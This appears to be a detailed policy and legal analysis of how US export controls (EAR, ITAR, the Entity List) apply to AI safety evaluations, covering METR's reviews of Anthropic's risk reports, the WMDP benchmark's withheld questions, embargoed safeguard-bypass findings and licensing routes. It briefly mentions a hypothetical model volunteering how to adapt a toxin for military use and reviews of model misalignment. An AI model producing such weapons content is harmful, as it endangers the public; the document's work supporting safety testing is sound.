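Researchers lose the exclusion if they give up the freedom to publish or decide not to publish. Berkeley Lab (LBNL) tells its staff that a project qualifies only if no sponsor or government body has to approve publication and nobody has limited the team by citizenship. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* also lists prepublication review and controls on who may see the research among the conditions that may void the exclusion. This is cautious, because BIS accepts several kinds of prepublication review.

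| Condition | Effect under section 734.8 |
|---|---|
| A sponsor must approve publication | The results are unprotected until the restriction ends |
| A sponsor checks only that the draft does not accidentally reveal its own proprietary information | The results stay protected |
| Someone checks only whether publication would harm patent rights | The results stay protected if the delay is temporary |
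| A federal agency or federally funded research centre reviews its own scientists' work under its usual system | The results stay protected |
| Researchers voluntarily submit a draft to the US government | The results stay protected if the researchers release them in line with the review |
| A funder limits which nationalities may take part | The results are probably unprotected while the limit applies |
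| A confidentiality agreement covers what the evaluators find | Those findings are unprotected |
| The team decides to keep a finding private | That finding is unprotected |
| A grant contains a general reminder to obey export law | No effect |

AI companies often let outsiders test a model before release, under a confidentiality agreement. If the agreement protects only what the company handed over, such as the model's design, and lets the company check the draft for that information, it resembles the sponsor review that BIS accepts. If it also covers what the evaluators discover, they are not free to publish and the exclusion does not apply. Even the narrower agreement may not qualify, because BIS refers to a "sponsor of research", and a company that lends a model without paying for the work may not be one.

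BIS gives limits on foreign participants as an example of a national security control that the government may attach to research it funds. Such research qualifies as fundamental research once the team has satisfied the controls and is free to publish. Universities, however, generally treat a citizenship limit as disqualifying research from the exclusion. A funder that bars Chinese nationals from an open evaluation to avoid violating export law may therefore make the project subject to that law.

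Embargoes cause a similar problem. A safety researcher who finds a way round a model's safeguards will often promise to keep it secret until the company has fixed the flaw. BIS provides for a temporary delay only in connection with patents, so the finding is probably unprotected during the embargo. It regains protection when the embargo ends, because BIS allows results to qualify once every restriction has expired.

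A team that chooses to keep a finding private loses the protection, even if no contract or sponsor requires secrecy. BIS makes no exception for people who withhold information to protect the public.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in late 2026, under different terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the public, redacted version of a longer internal document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version, including examples withheld from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

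This arrangement fails the test in section 734.8 because METR was not free to publish while Anthropic held a veto, even though Anthropic never used it. The draft was therefore not protected as fundamental research. On 20 October METR posted the review on its website, and from then on it was published information that anyone could send anywhere. The withheld examples remained unpublished, so if a METR researcher had described one of them to a colleague in London that afternoon, the conversation would have been an export.

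It would almost certainly have been lawful. Examples of how a company monitors its own models are not on the control list, so they are EAR99 at most and would not normally need a licence for export to Britain. METR's promises to Anthropic were a much bigger obstacle than BIS's rules.

The terms of the second review were much closer to the review that BIS allows a sponsor. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The terms still differed slightly from what BIS allows, because a figure that METR worked out from Anthropic's data is also non-public information, and a right to delete it goes beyond protecting what Anthropic supplied.

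A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see the redacted parts of METR's related report on AI research and development at Anthropic. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December 2026, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

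Neither letter mentions export law, which would probably not prevent Anthropic from sending a confidential copy to Westminster. Sending it from California would be an export, and information that speeds up AI development could well count as technology. But no entry on the list covers that information, so Anthropic could send the copy without a licence unless BIS had told it otherwise. If the redacted pages described how to produce a listed toxin, a confidential copy might need a licence, even for a friendly parliament, though the EAR would not have stopped Anthropic from publishing those pages in full.

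### How the WMDP benchmark handled the problem

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a somewhat older attempt to sort dangerous questions into public and private ones, and the best documented. It released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not the worst of it, such as an earlier step toward something harmful or one component among several.

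When experts flagged a question as worrying, the project team immediately dropped it. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, but used them to check whether the public questions were a good substitute for the more dangerous ones. It tested two models on both sets, before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. Each model's accuracy on the private set was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions. The team could publish that finding without publishing any of the 122 questions.

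The authors came from companies and non-profits as well as universities, and some worked at institutions in India and Japan. Under today's rules, a team like this could circulate draft questions among its foreign co-authors as long as it intended to publish them. Once it permanently withdrew a question from publication, sending the unchanged question to the co-author in Hyderabad would be an export of unpublished information, and the team would have to classify it first.

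The lawyers' work under the ITAR was probably more important than their work under the EAR. Posting a question online takes it out of the EAR, even if it contains listed technology, but does not by itself take technical data out of the ITAR. The companies and non-profits in the group also could not have claimed fundamental research under the ITAR. So the team filtered its questions more strictly than the EAR required for publication. It was right to do so, because the 122 questions would be just as dangerous whatever their legal status.

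The WMDP benchmark was still in use in 2026. A laboratory in Beijing can download its public questions as freely as one in Boston. A foreign group that wants to repeat the experiment with the private questions has to ask the Americans who hold them, who would have to consider whether they need an export licence to share them.

### Open methods and withheld findings

Like Li and colleagues, many evaluators now publish how they tested a model and withhold the most alarming results. Suppose the Chicago team posts the method, test code and overall score of its toxin test, along with the forty questions on ordinary laboratory practice and their answers. It withholds the ten questions on making the toxin and the transcripts in which the model answered them well.

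The team can discuss everything in the first group with anyone, including a colleague at an institution on the Entity List, because it is published. The second group is subject to the EAR, so emailing the ten answers to one toxin specialist in Shanghai may well require a licence, even if she has promised to keep them secret and only wants to check the grading.

Yet the EAR would not apply to the same ten answers if the team posted them publicly, even though the private email is safer. The exclusion depends on whether information is openly available, regardless of how dangerous it is. Export controls exist to keep information from particular countries, and a licence requirement achieves nothing once those countries can read the information online. The rules were also written for ordinary science, where most secrecy is commercial, so they are poorly suited to secrecy meant to prevent a catastrophe.

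It would be unwise to use this as a loophole. Posting instructions for a toxin could get people killed, and it might breach a funding agreement. If any of the answers fell under Category XIV of the Munitions List, posting them without approval could itself violate the ITAR. The exclusion for published information does not cover nuclear weapons information that counts as Restricted Data, because that information is classified. Posting the file at a secret web address known only to the specialist in Shanghai would not help either, because that amounts to sending it to her directly.

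The team can safely publish more of the conclusion. Foreign colleagues most need to know that the model correctly answered most of the hardest questions, and stating this discloses no technology for making anything. If the team is unsure how much to reveal, it can voluntarily show the draft to the US government and publish what remains after the review without losing the exclusion.

### The dispute over narrowing the exclusion

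Some members of Congress think that the protection for open research now helps the Chinese military. Mayer Brown lists three reports from the House Select Committee on China: *CCP on the Quad* in September 2024, *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* a year later (written with the House education committee), and *Containment Breach* in December 2025. Congressional reports and committee commentary describe joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships as routes by which research funded by American taxpayers reaches China's weapons developers.

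In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who also held a position at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. They counted about 58 of the professor's co-authored papers that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them written with that centre. They raised a possible breach of a law on NASA's funds, which is separate from the export rules. The export rules did not prohibit writing the papers if they came from fundamental research, and critics object to that.

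One response is the Protecting American Research and Talent Act (H.R. 5253 and S. 2755), a September 2025 bill that would deny universities federal money for such partnerships. It applies to fundamental research with a "covered entity", which includes any Chinese university that does research or other work in support of national defence, and any institution on the Section 1286 list, a Pentagon list of problematic foreign partners. The bill would not change the exclusion in section 734.8 or affect an AI company that pays for its own evaluations. It would affect a university team with a federal grant and a co-author at a covered university in Shanghai.

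A draft amendment to the annual defence bill was more intrusive. It would have required universities to keep track of researchers who had worked on Pentagon-funded projects related to dual-use controlled items, even after they left, and to report to the Commerce Department any later work with designated foreign entities.

The case for open science still begins with the Corson panel's argument that restricting universities does more harm than good. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quotes experts who expect the latest restrictions to substantially harm American research and innovation. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the matter, but many Americans support the argument too. On AI testing specifically, Li and colleagues also complained that private tests limit research into reducing misuse, and White concedes in a letter that secrecy makes findings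 hard to check.

For AI evaluation, the advocates of openness have the better case, because the most dangerous findings are already outside the exclusion. Narrowing it would mainly affect methods, benign question sets and scores, which foreign evaluators need most when checking each other's work. The critics' stronger point is that a visitor who spends two years building evaluations learns things that never appear in a paper, which is what worried Corson's panel.

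Funding agencies have moved faster than Congress. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to its research blacklist, which had concentrated on institutions with military links. The National Science Foundation, which used to decide such cases one by one, is going further and will ban the researchers it funds from working with restricted organisations or their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) dates the announcement to 8 July and the planned start to fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. An American team could then lose its grant over a joint evaluation with a listed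 Chinese laboratory, even if the work was lawful under the EAR.

The legislation has made less progress. Congress left the tracking amendment out of the defence bill. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act was still a proposal when Mayer Brown reviewed it in March 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. BIS's text of section 734.8, current to mid-August 2026, still has the wording BIS adopted in 2016.

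## Sharing controlled parts with foreign colleagues

The ten withheld answers from the toxin test are unpublished and probably fall under 1E001. Whether the Chicago team may show them to a colleague depends on who the colleague is and has little to do with distance. For example, the team might need a licence to show the answers to someone at the next desk but not to email them to Toronto.

### What counts as a release

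The deemed-export rule applies when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS excludes object code, the compiled form of a program. The exclusion rarely helps evaluators, who mostly share test code as source.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, looking at something is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code, so there is no release when a visitor walks past a screen of transcripts without reading them. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for researchers, notes that training and electronic access can also release technology. Hiring a foreign researcher is not in itself a deemed export.

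Anyone who causes a release by using a password or decryption key needs the same permission they would need to export the contents. The ITAR, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, are stricter. A team needs authorisation just to give a foreign person a password that could open a file of technical data, even if that person never uses it.

Under the ITAR, a team can back up unclassified technical data on a server in Ireland without exporting it, provided the data is encrypted end to end to a set standard. This rule does not let the team send the encrypted file to an Irish colleague who lacks authorisation, because the intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone already authorised. It also excludes servers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The EAR have a similar provision.

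### Who counts as a foreign person

The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents (green card holders). BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms that naturalised citizens are also exempt. Refugees and people with asylum are generally exempt too. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore see the ten answers on the same terms as a US citizen, but one on a student or work visa cannot.

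Organisations can be foreign persons too. The ITAR definition (eCFR, *§ 120.63 Foreign person*) includes foreign governments and their agencies, international organisations, and companies not organised to do business in the United States. A British government institute is therefore a foreign person, even when its staff meet an American company in San Francisco.

Before an evaluation exists, employers often have to say whether a foreign worker's job will need an export licence. The US visa form I-129 requires those sponsoring certain foreign workers to certify this, as the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. An AI company that hires a foreign biologist must answer without knowing what its next model will write about pathogens.

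### How each set of rules assigns a country

Under the EAR, a foreign person counts as a national of the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, they count as a national of every country where they have ever been a citizen or are now a permanent resident. For example, according to the law firm WSGR, BIS treats a Haitian who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, while the State Department treats them as both Canadian and Haitian.

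The EAR rule is easier to apply, though it can produce odd results. For example, a Canadian who becomes a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. If someone's status is uncertain, an employer can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

The ITAR rule can be difficult for foreign employers to follow, because asking staff about former nationalities may break human rights law in Canada, Australia or the European Union. The State Department proposed in 2022 to stop counting citizenships that a person no longer holds, but the definition still includes them, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* shows. A British researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago counts as British under the EAR, but as both British and Chinese under the ITAR.

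Once BIS has assigned a person a country, their employer needs a licence to share controlled information with them only if sending the same information to that country would need one. BIS reviews the application under the policy it applies to actual exports there.

The rules also apply when foreign colleagues share the technology further. If a London company receives controlled technology from Chicago and shows it to a Chinese employee who is not a permanent resident of Britain, BIS treats this as a re-export to China, and the London company is responsible for any licence. BIS exempts some releases to a foreign company's own regular employees, but the Chicago team would be wise to ask who will see the technology.

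### Why an all-American evaluation can involve exports

In their December 2025 article, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an American company can break export law while testing its own model, in good faith, entirely inside the United States. An American in a Manhattan office who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian is exporting to Canada, and a tester in Washington who sends results to a British citizen in Palo Alto is exporting to Britain. Working with a foreign colleague to repair safeguards that proved inadequate in testing can also be an export, so one round of testing may need several authorisations from two agencies.

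A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can postpone its release, restrict the testing to Americans or risk a violation. Bloomfield and colleagues worry most that companies will test less. They also note that the pool of experts is small and international. For example, a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in DNA order screening and helped to fix them had authors at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain.

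Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if nothing crosses a border, but it is a violation only if it required a licence and none was obtained. Certain biological technology can go to members of the Australia Group without a licence, and Canada, Britain, Switzerland and every EU country belong to the group. Researchers in the United States can therefore share much of the biology on the Commerce Department's control list with a Canadian in Manhattan or a Briton in Palo Alto without a licence. The EAR mainly affect sharing with colleagues from countries outside the group, such as China.

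The argument is much stronger for the ITAR, which require authorisation for almost any foreign colleague. Nobody knows how often a biological evaluation produces ITAR technical data. But Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute and an ITAR specialist asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, and the institute has not named the categories, so the experiment shows only that the problem can arise.

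Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the present rules, which give companies a reason to find out what a model can do before releasing it. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, its developer may be responsible for an export. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to preserve this incentive while making testing easier.

### The lawful routes and what they cost

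#### Sharing without a licence

The easiest option for 1E001 material is to share it only with colleagues from Australia Group countries, which requires no application or waiting. This option does not cover ITAR material, so the team still needs someone who can tell whether an answer belongs under 1E001 or Category XIV.

License Exception GOV lets a team share controlled technology with a foreign ministry or agency, or an international organisation, that is working with the US or an allied government on a programme for biodefence or for stopping the spread of weapons. The recipient must use the technology for official, non-commercial purposes. The exception adds little for a British institute, which can already receive much of this technology without a licence. It might help with a government evaluator in Singapore, which does not belong to the Australia Group. The team would have to show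 that the evaluator's work is part of such a programme, which may be hard if the evaluator is an AI institute whose job is to test models in general.

#### Applying to BIS

Anyone outside these routes needs a licence, and "a month or more" now looks like an optimistic estimate of the wait. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that average processing times rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, based on BIS's reports to Congress. BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications over the same period. By law it must decide an application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days, but a July letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cites reports that BIS has held routine applications indefinitely.

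CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by a Washington think tank, found even longer waits. Of the technology exporters who responded, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 33% more than 300. Only 31 gave substantive answers, and the survey could not separate licences for allied countries from licences for rivals. BIS's averages are a better guide, though they also combine licences for machine parts with licences for conversations. Even a 62-day review is too slow for a test that has to finish in three weeks.

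With a multi-year licence, a company can avoid repeating that delay for each exchange. BIS can allow repeated transfers of specified technology to named foreign parties, so a company that expects to work with the same Singaporean toxicologist on five models could apply once. The technology is difficult to describe in the application, because a licence for information on producing one toxin will not cover a transcript that also discusses producing another.

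#### Applying to the State Department

A team normally needs a licence to share ITAR material with foreign colleagues, whether in person, by telephone or in writing. For continuing work, it might instead propose a technical assistance agreement, a contract that the State Department approves. The department can also authorise transfers for several years, though the first approval can take a month or more.

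Preparing the application takes expertise that few AI evaluators have. An exporter of technical data must register with the State Department, which costs at least $3,000 a year, according to PolicyRisk. An "empowered official" must sign the application. This official must be a US person who is employed by the applicant, holds a position of authority, knows the export rules and is free to refuse to sign.

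Allies have some exemptions, but Bloomfield and colleagues say these do not cover controlled information about biological agents. The State Department finalised its exemption for Britain and Australia in December 2025. DLA Piper (2026) says that departments and agencies of the UK's national government now explicitly qualify as authorised users. That could make it easier to share controlled information on some other military subjects with a British government evaluator, but the State Department did not change its list of excluded technologies.

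An ITAR exemption in the eCFR lets an American university disclose unclassified technical data, inside the United States, to foreign researchers who are its full-time regular employees. They must live in the country throughout their employment and must not be nationals of an embargoed country such as China. The university must also tell them in writing not to pass the information to other foreign persons. The exemption's text does not exclude biological agents, but Bloomfield and colleagues say that ITAR exemptions generally don't apply to them, so a university should ask the State Department before relying on this one. AI companies cannot use the exemption, and most doctoral students don't qualify because they are not full-time employees.

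#### Keeping the work among US persons

A company can avoid licences by giving controlled parts only to US persons. This saves time but loses expertise, especially in fields with few specialists. US persons include green-card holders as well as citizens. Neither set of rules gives a company a reason to exclude green-card holders, and a company that limits a team to citizens may break American anti-discrimination law.

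If other people in the building are foreign persons, the company will usually also need a technology control plan, a written set of measures to keep controlled information from people who lack permission. For an AI laboratory, Just Security recommends these measures:

- logs of staff members' exchanges with internal models
- screening of personnel
- digital and physical security
- training in export rules
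- regular audits.

The logs matter because a foreign employee who questions an unreleased model may receive controlled information that no colleague has seen. A control plan takes money and staff time to set up, but the company can reuse it for every model. The plan is meant to keep controlled information away from people without a licence, so it does not replace one.

Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American laboratories keep recruiting foreign researchers while protecting national security. That would be fairer than judging people by nationality alone. But a company's own vetting cannot replace a licence that BIS or the State Department requires.

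### One evaluation with four foreign colleagues

Suppose a Canadian, a Briton, an Indian and a Chinese citizen join the toxin test. All four live in Chicago on temporary visas, work full time for the university and have never held another nationality. None has a connection that would create a separate restriction. The material includes the ten answers, the harmless parts of the evaluation, and one transcript in which the model explained, without being asked, how to adapt the toxin for military use.

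| Colleague | Method, scores and forty ordinary answers (EAR99) | Ten answers on making the toxin (1E001) | Passage on military use (ITAR Category XIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | No licence | No licence | State Department licence, unless the university exemption applies |
| British | No licence | No licence | State Department licence, unless the university exemption applies |
| Indian | No licence | No licence | State Department licence, unless the university exemption applies |
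| Chinese | No licence | BIS licence | No exemption, and the State Department's policy is to refuse a licence |

India joined the Australia Group in 2018, so the Indian colleague should get the same treatment as a Canadian for this material.

Small changes in the facts would change the table. If the Chinese colleague obtained a green card, she could see everything. If the Briton had once been a Chinese citizen, he could still read the ten answers without a licence, but the State Department would treat releasing the military passage to him as an export to both China and Britain. If all four worked for an AI company, the university exemption would no longer apply, and the company would need a State Department licence for the Canadian, the Briton and the Indian.

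The team's best arrangement is to give the Chinese researcher the method, the test code, the scores and the forty ordinary questions. These make up most of the work, and she could run the statistics for the whole evaluation without seeing a controlled answer. If she is the team's only toxin specialist, however, the team loses her judgement on the ten controlled answers, where it needs her most. A BIS licence might let her review them, but at 2025 processing speeds it would take about two months, and BIS might refuse.

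The military passage is more troublesome because nobody planned for it. The team can't know whether a transcript contains ITAR-controlled material until someone reads it, so a cautious team would have a US person check each transcript before anyone else opens it. This might take a day for 50 questions. An evaluation with thousands of long transcripts would need either many qualified readers or software to find the doubtful passages, and the software will miss some.

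### Requests for a general authorisation

In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which advises the President, asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. In OpenAI's reply of 27 October, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the office to direct BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls either to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work or to confirm that no authorisation is necessary. The request covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work "and other sensitive domains". Either step would let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licence process.

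OpenAI had good reason to ask, but its request is very broad. Lehane does not explain who would do the vetting, which nationalities would qualify or what records a company would keep. A general authorisation this broad could let a company share weapons information with almost anyone by calling the work safety testing.

Bloomfield and colleagues make a more careful proposal, in two parts. They want both agencies to publish guidance explaining which kinds of licence suit an evaluation, with a fast review and a guaranteed response time. BIS should also confirm that honest testing does not break its separate limits on Americans' assistance with weapons. And they want a safe harbour, meaning a new exception in each set of rules that would let approved organisations test with foreign specialists without applying case by case. The conditions might include:

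- participants only from specified low-risk countries
- biosecurity procedures and personnel screening at each organisation
- records that the government can inspect
- periodic audits.

They would extend similar treatment to chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, since companies usually do these tests together.

The safe harbour would matter most under the ITAR. Many colleagues from low-risk countries can already receive 1E001 material without a licence, so a new EAR exception limited to those countries would add relatively little. An ITAR exemption would let Canadian, British and perhaps Indian specialists read passages that are now closed to them, but it would be harder to obtain than an EAR exception because those passages concern military use. Guidance would be quicker and cheaper. A page from BIS confirming how the Australia Group rule applies to answer keys and transcripts would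 settle many ordinary cases.

By early December 2026 neither agency had publicly adopted any of these proposals. The summary of BIS's November interim rule does not mention safety testing. Crowell & Moring describe two ITAR rules that the State Department issued on 18 September. One narrows controls on uncrewed underwater vehicles, and the other mainly clarifies when the department refuses licences.

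There is little sign that BIS will act soon. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first eighteen months, with high staff turnover and less public engagement than usual, though the agency has signalled more rule-making. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while talking less with industry. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so OpenAI or another large developer may already have one for its own team, but a small evaluator would still have to apply separately.

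## Checking the receiving organisation and the intended use

The Chicago team's method of asking a model each question five times is EAR99, so the team can normally email it to a colleague in Shanghai without a licence, even before publishing it. But if the colleague works for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, the team needs a licence, and BIS would probably refuse it.

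Part 744 of the EAR restricts some exports according to who receives them or what the recipient will do with them. Four of the rules in the eCFR's *Control Policy* matter most to evaluators.

| Rule | When it applies | Does it cover an unpublished EAR99 method going to China? | What the sender has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (744.11 and 744.16) | A listed organisation is a party to the transaction, for example as recipient or go-between | Yes, if the organisation's entry covers all items subject to the EAR | Nothing, because the listing is enough |
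| Weapons end uses (744.2 to 744.4) | Someone will use the item in certain nuclear or missile work, or for chemical or biological weapons | Yes | That someone will use the item this way |
| Military end use (744.21) | The item is for a military use or a military user | No, because for China the rule covers only specified items with ECCNs | That the item is at least partly for such a use or user |
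| Military intelligence (744.22) | The item is for a military-intelligence use or user | Yes | That the item is at least partly for such a use or user |

Under the definition in Part 772 of the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person disregarded facts or avoided learning them. A team that has heard that a guest works for an army intelligence unit therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

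### Chinese laboratories on the Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. To list an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

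BIS added BAAI to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, saying that BAAI had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). It also said that BAAI and a second company had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

On 16 January 2025, BIS added Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM language models, to the Entity List along with nine other companies, most of which have Zhipu in their names. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that these companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

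The entries for BAAI and Zhipu require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse it. No licence exception is available.

BIS explained each decision in only a sentence or two and did not publish its evidence. BAAI condemned its listing and asked Washington to reverse it. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports BAAI's statement that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Both could be true of an institute that also does defence work, so the reply doesn't rule out such work. But it suggests that the listing affects an organisation that foreign evaluators have reason to talk to.

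Several other listed organisations could plausibly appear on an evaluator's guest list:

- 4Paradigm, a Beijing AI company, has been on the list since March 2023.
- BIS added the University of Science and Technology of China in May 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), along with a group of mostly quantum-research bodies. It accused them of acquiring or trying to acquire American items.
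- BIS lists institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences individually. They include its Institute of Physics and, since January 2025, the Changchun optics institute named in BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).
- The Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes have been on the list since December 2021. One institute specialises in toxicology and another in microbiology, so their staff might well take an interest in a toxin evaluation.

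DeepSeek is a harder case because the interagency committee approved it for listing in 2025, but BIS had still not published the listing in June 2026, according to the Reuters story *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (Malay Mail, 2026). Unnamed sources said that the official in charge of BIS wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek was not among the seven companies that BIS added in November.

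The committee's approval does not create a licence requirement until BIS publishes the listing or notifies an exporter directly. But a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. A team that knows of this claim should ask what DeepSeek wants an unpublished method for before sharing it.

Being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not by itself create an export licence requirement, though the list is easy to confuse with the Entity List. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's list includes Alibaba and Baidu. Both companies reject the label. *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains what the list means for defence contractors, who must keep the listed companies out of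 their supply chains.

#### Subsidiaries of listed companies

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" about six weeks later, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. For now, the restrictions generally apply only to organisations on the list, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains. The online regulations still include the 50% wording, which could mislead readers.

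An unlisted subsidiary of Zhipu can therefore receive an EAR99 method without a licence in December 2026, if it is not passing the method to its parent. Sending it the same method in mid-January 2027 may require a licence. A team planning an exchange for early 2027 should find out now who owns the recipient.

BIS can also list a subsidiary without its parent. In November 2026 it listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The announcement did not list Alibaba itself.

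### What can still go to a listed laboratory

The Entity List covers only items that are subject to the EAR, so BAAI and Zhipu may receive published information like anyone else.

| Material | Can the Chicago team send it to BAAI or Zhipu without a licence? |
|---|---|
| A paper, question set or test code on a public website | Yes |
| A draft for a co-author there, if the team intends to publish everything in it | Yes |
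| An overall score that the team has not published | Probably, because a bare score is hardly technology, but publishing it first is safer |
| An unpublished method or private test code | No |
| The ten withheld answers on making the toxin | No |

Licence applications face a presumption of refusal, so applying is rarely worthwhile for a harmless method. The team can publish the method instead. The EAR don't prevent the team from receiving BAAI's work, though Chinese law may restrict what BAAI can send.

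Conversation is riskier than sharing documents. An American can safely present a published paper to BAAI researchers, but the discussion afterwards may turn to unpublished details, such as how the team fixed a fault in its grader. A speaker can avoid this by posting a full technical appendix beforehand and keeping to it.

Re-exports are covered too, so a London institute would need a BIS licence to forward the Chicago team's unpublished method to Zhipu.

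### Weapons, armies and military intelligence

The weapons rules apply to every item subject to the EAR, however ordinary. A method for finding out which model gives the best answers about toxins would help a safety team decide which model needs stronger safeguards, but it would also help a weapons programme decide which model to use. If the Chicago team knew that someone would use its unpublished method for a weapons programme, the team would need a licence to send the method anywhere in the world. BIS would refuse the licence if the method made a material contribution to the programme.

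These rules apply to unlisted organisations too. In January 2025 BIS removed India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre from the Entity List. In the same notice, it reminded exporters that they still need a licence if they know an item will be used in certain nuclear activities in India.

The military end-use rule does little to restrict sharing evaluation knowledge with China. It defines military users broadly, including the national police and anyone whose work is intended to support military items. But for China it covers only specified items, such as certain machine tools, hydraulic fluids and related software. These all have ECCNs, so the rule does not cover an EAR99 method. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item subject to the EAR.

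The military-intelligence rule closes part of this gap. It covers every item, including EAR99 items, going to any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the Chinese armed forces. The regulations name the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example. BIS's default is to refuse a licence.

### Whether testing for weapons knowledge counts as helping a weapons programme

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what people do as well as what they send. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars US persons from "support" for the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. Similar bans cover nuclear explosives and missiles in many countries. "Support" includes performing any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. Under this rule, a US person includes anyone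 physically in the United States, so a British evaluator working in San Francisco must comply.

Section 744.6 expressly excludes published information from provisions on advanced chips, but not from the ban on supporting weapons work or military intelligence. An American who gave China's Joint Staff intelligence bureau a private course on published evaluation methods would therefore probably need a licence for the service.

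An evaluator who asks a model how to make a biological weapon might break this rule. If the model produces a workable design, the evaluator has arguably helped with "design", and the rule has no exception for good motives. The statute behind the rule is also broad. According to the Federal Register notice for BIS's 2021 revision of the rule, Congress directed the President to control Americans' activities "in connection with" these weapons.

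But the rule assumes that someone is working on a weapon, which is not the case in a good-faith test. The evaluator is testing what the model would tell a dangerous user, and the developer uses the result to fix its safeguards. The licensing standard supports this reading, because BIS asks whether the help would make a material contribution to weapons work, and a transcript that stays with the evaluator and the developer makes no such contribution.

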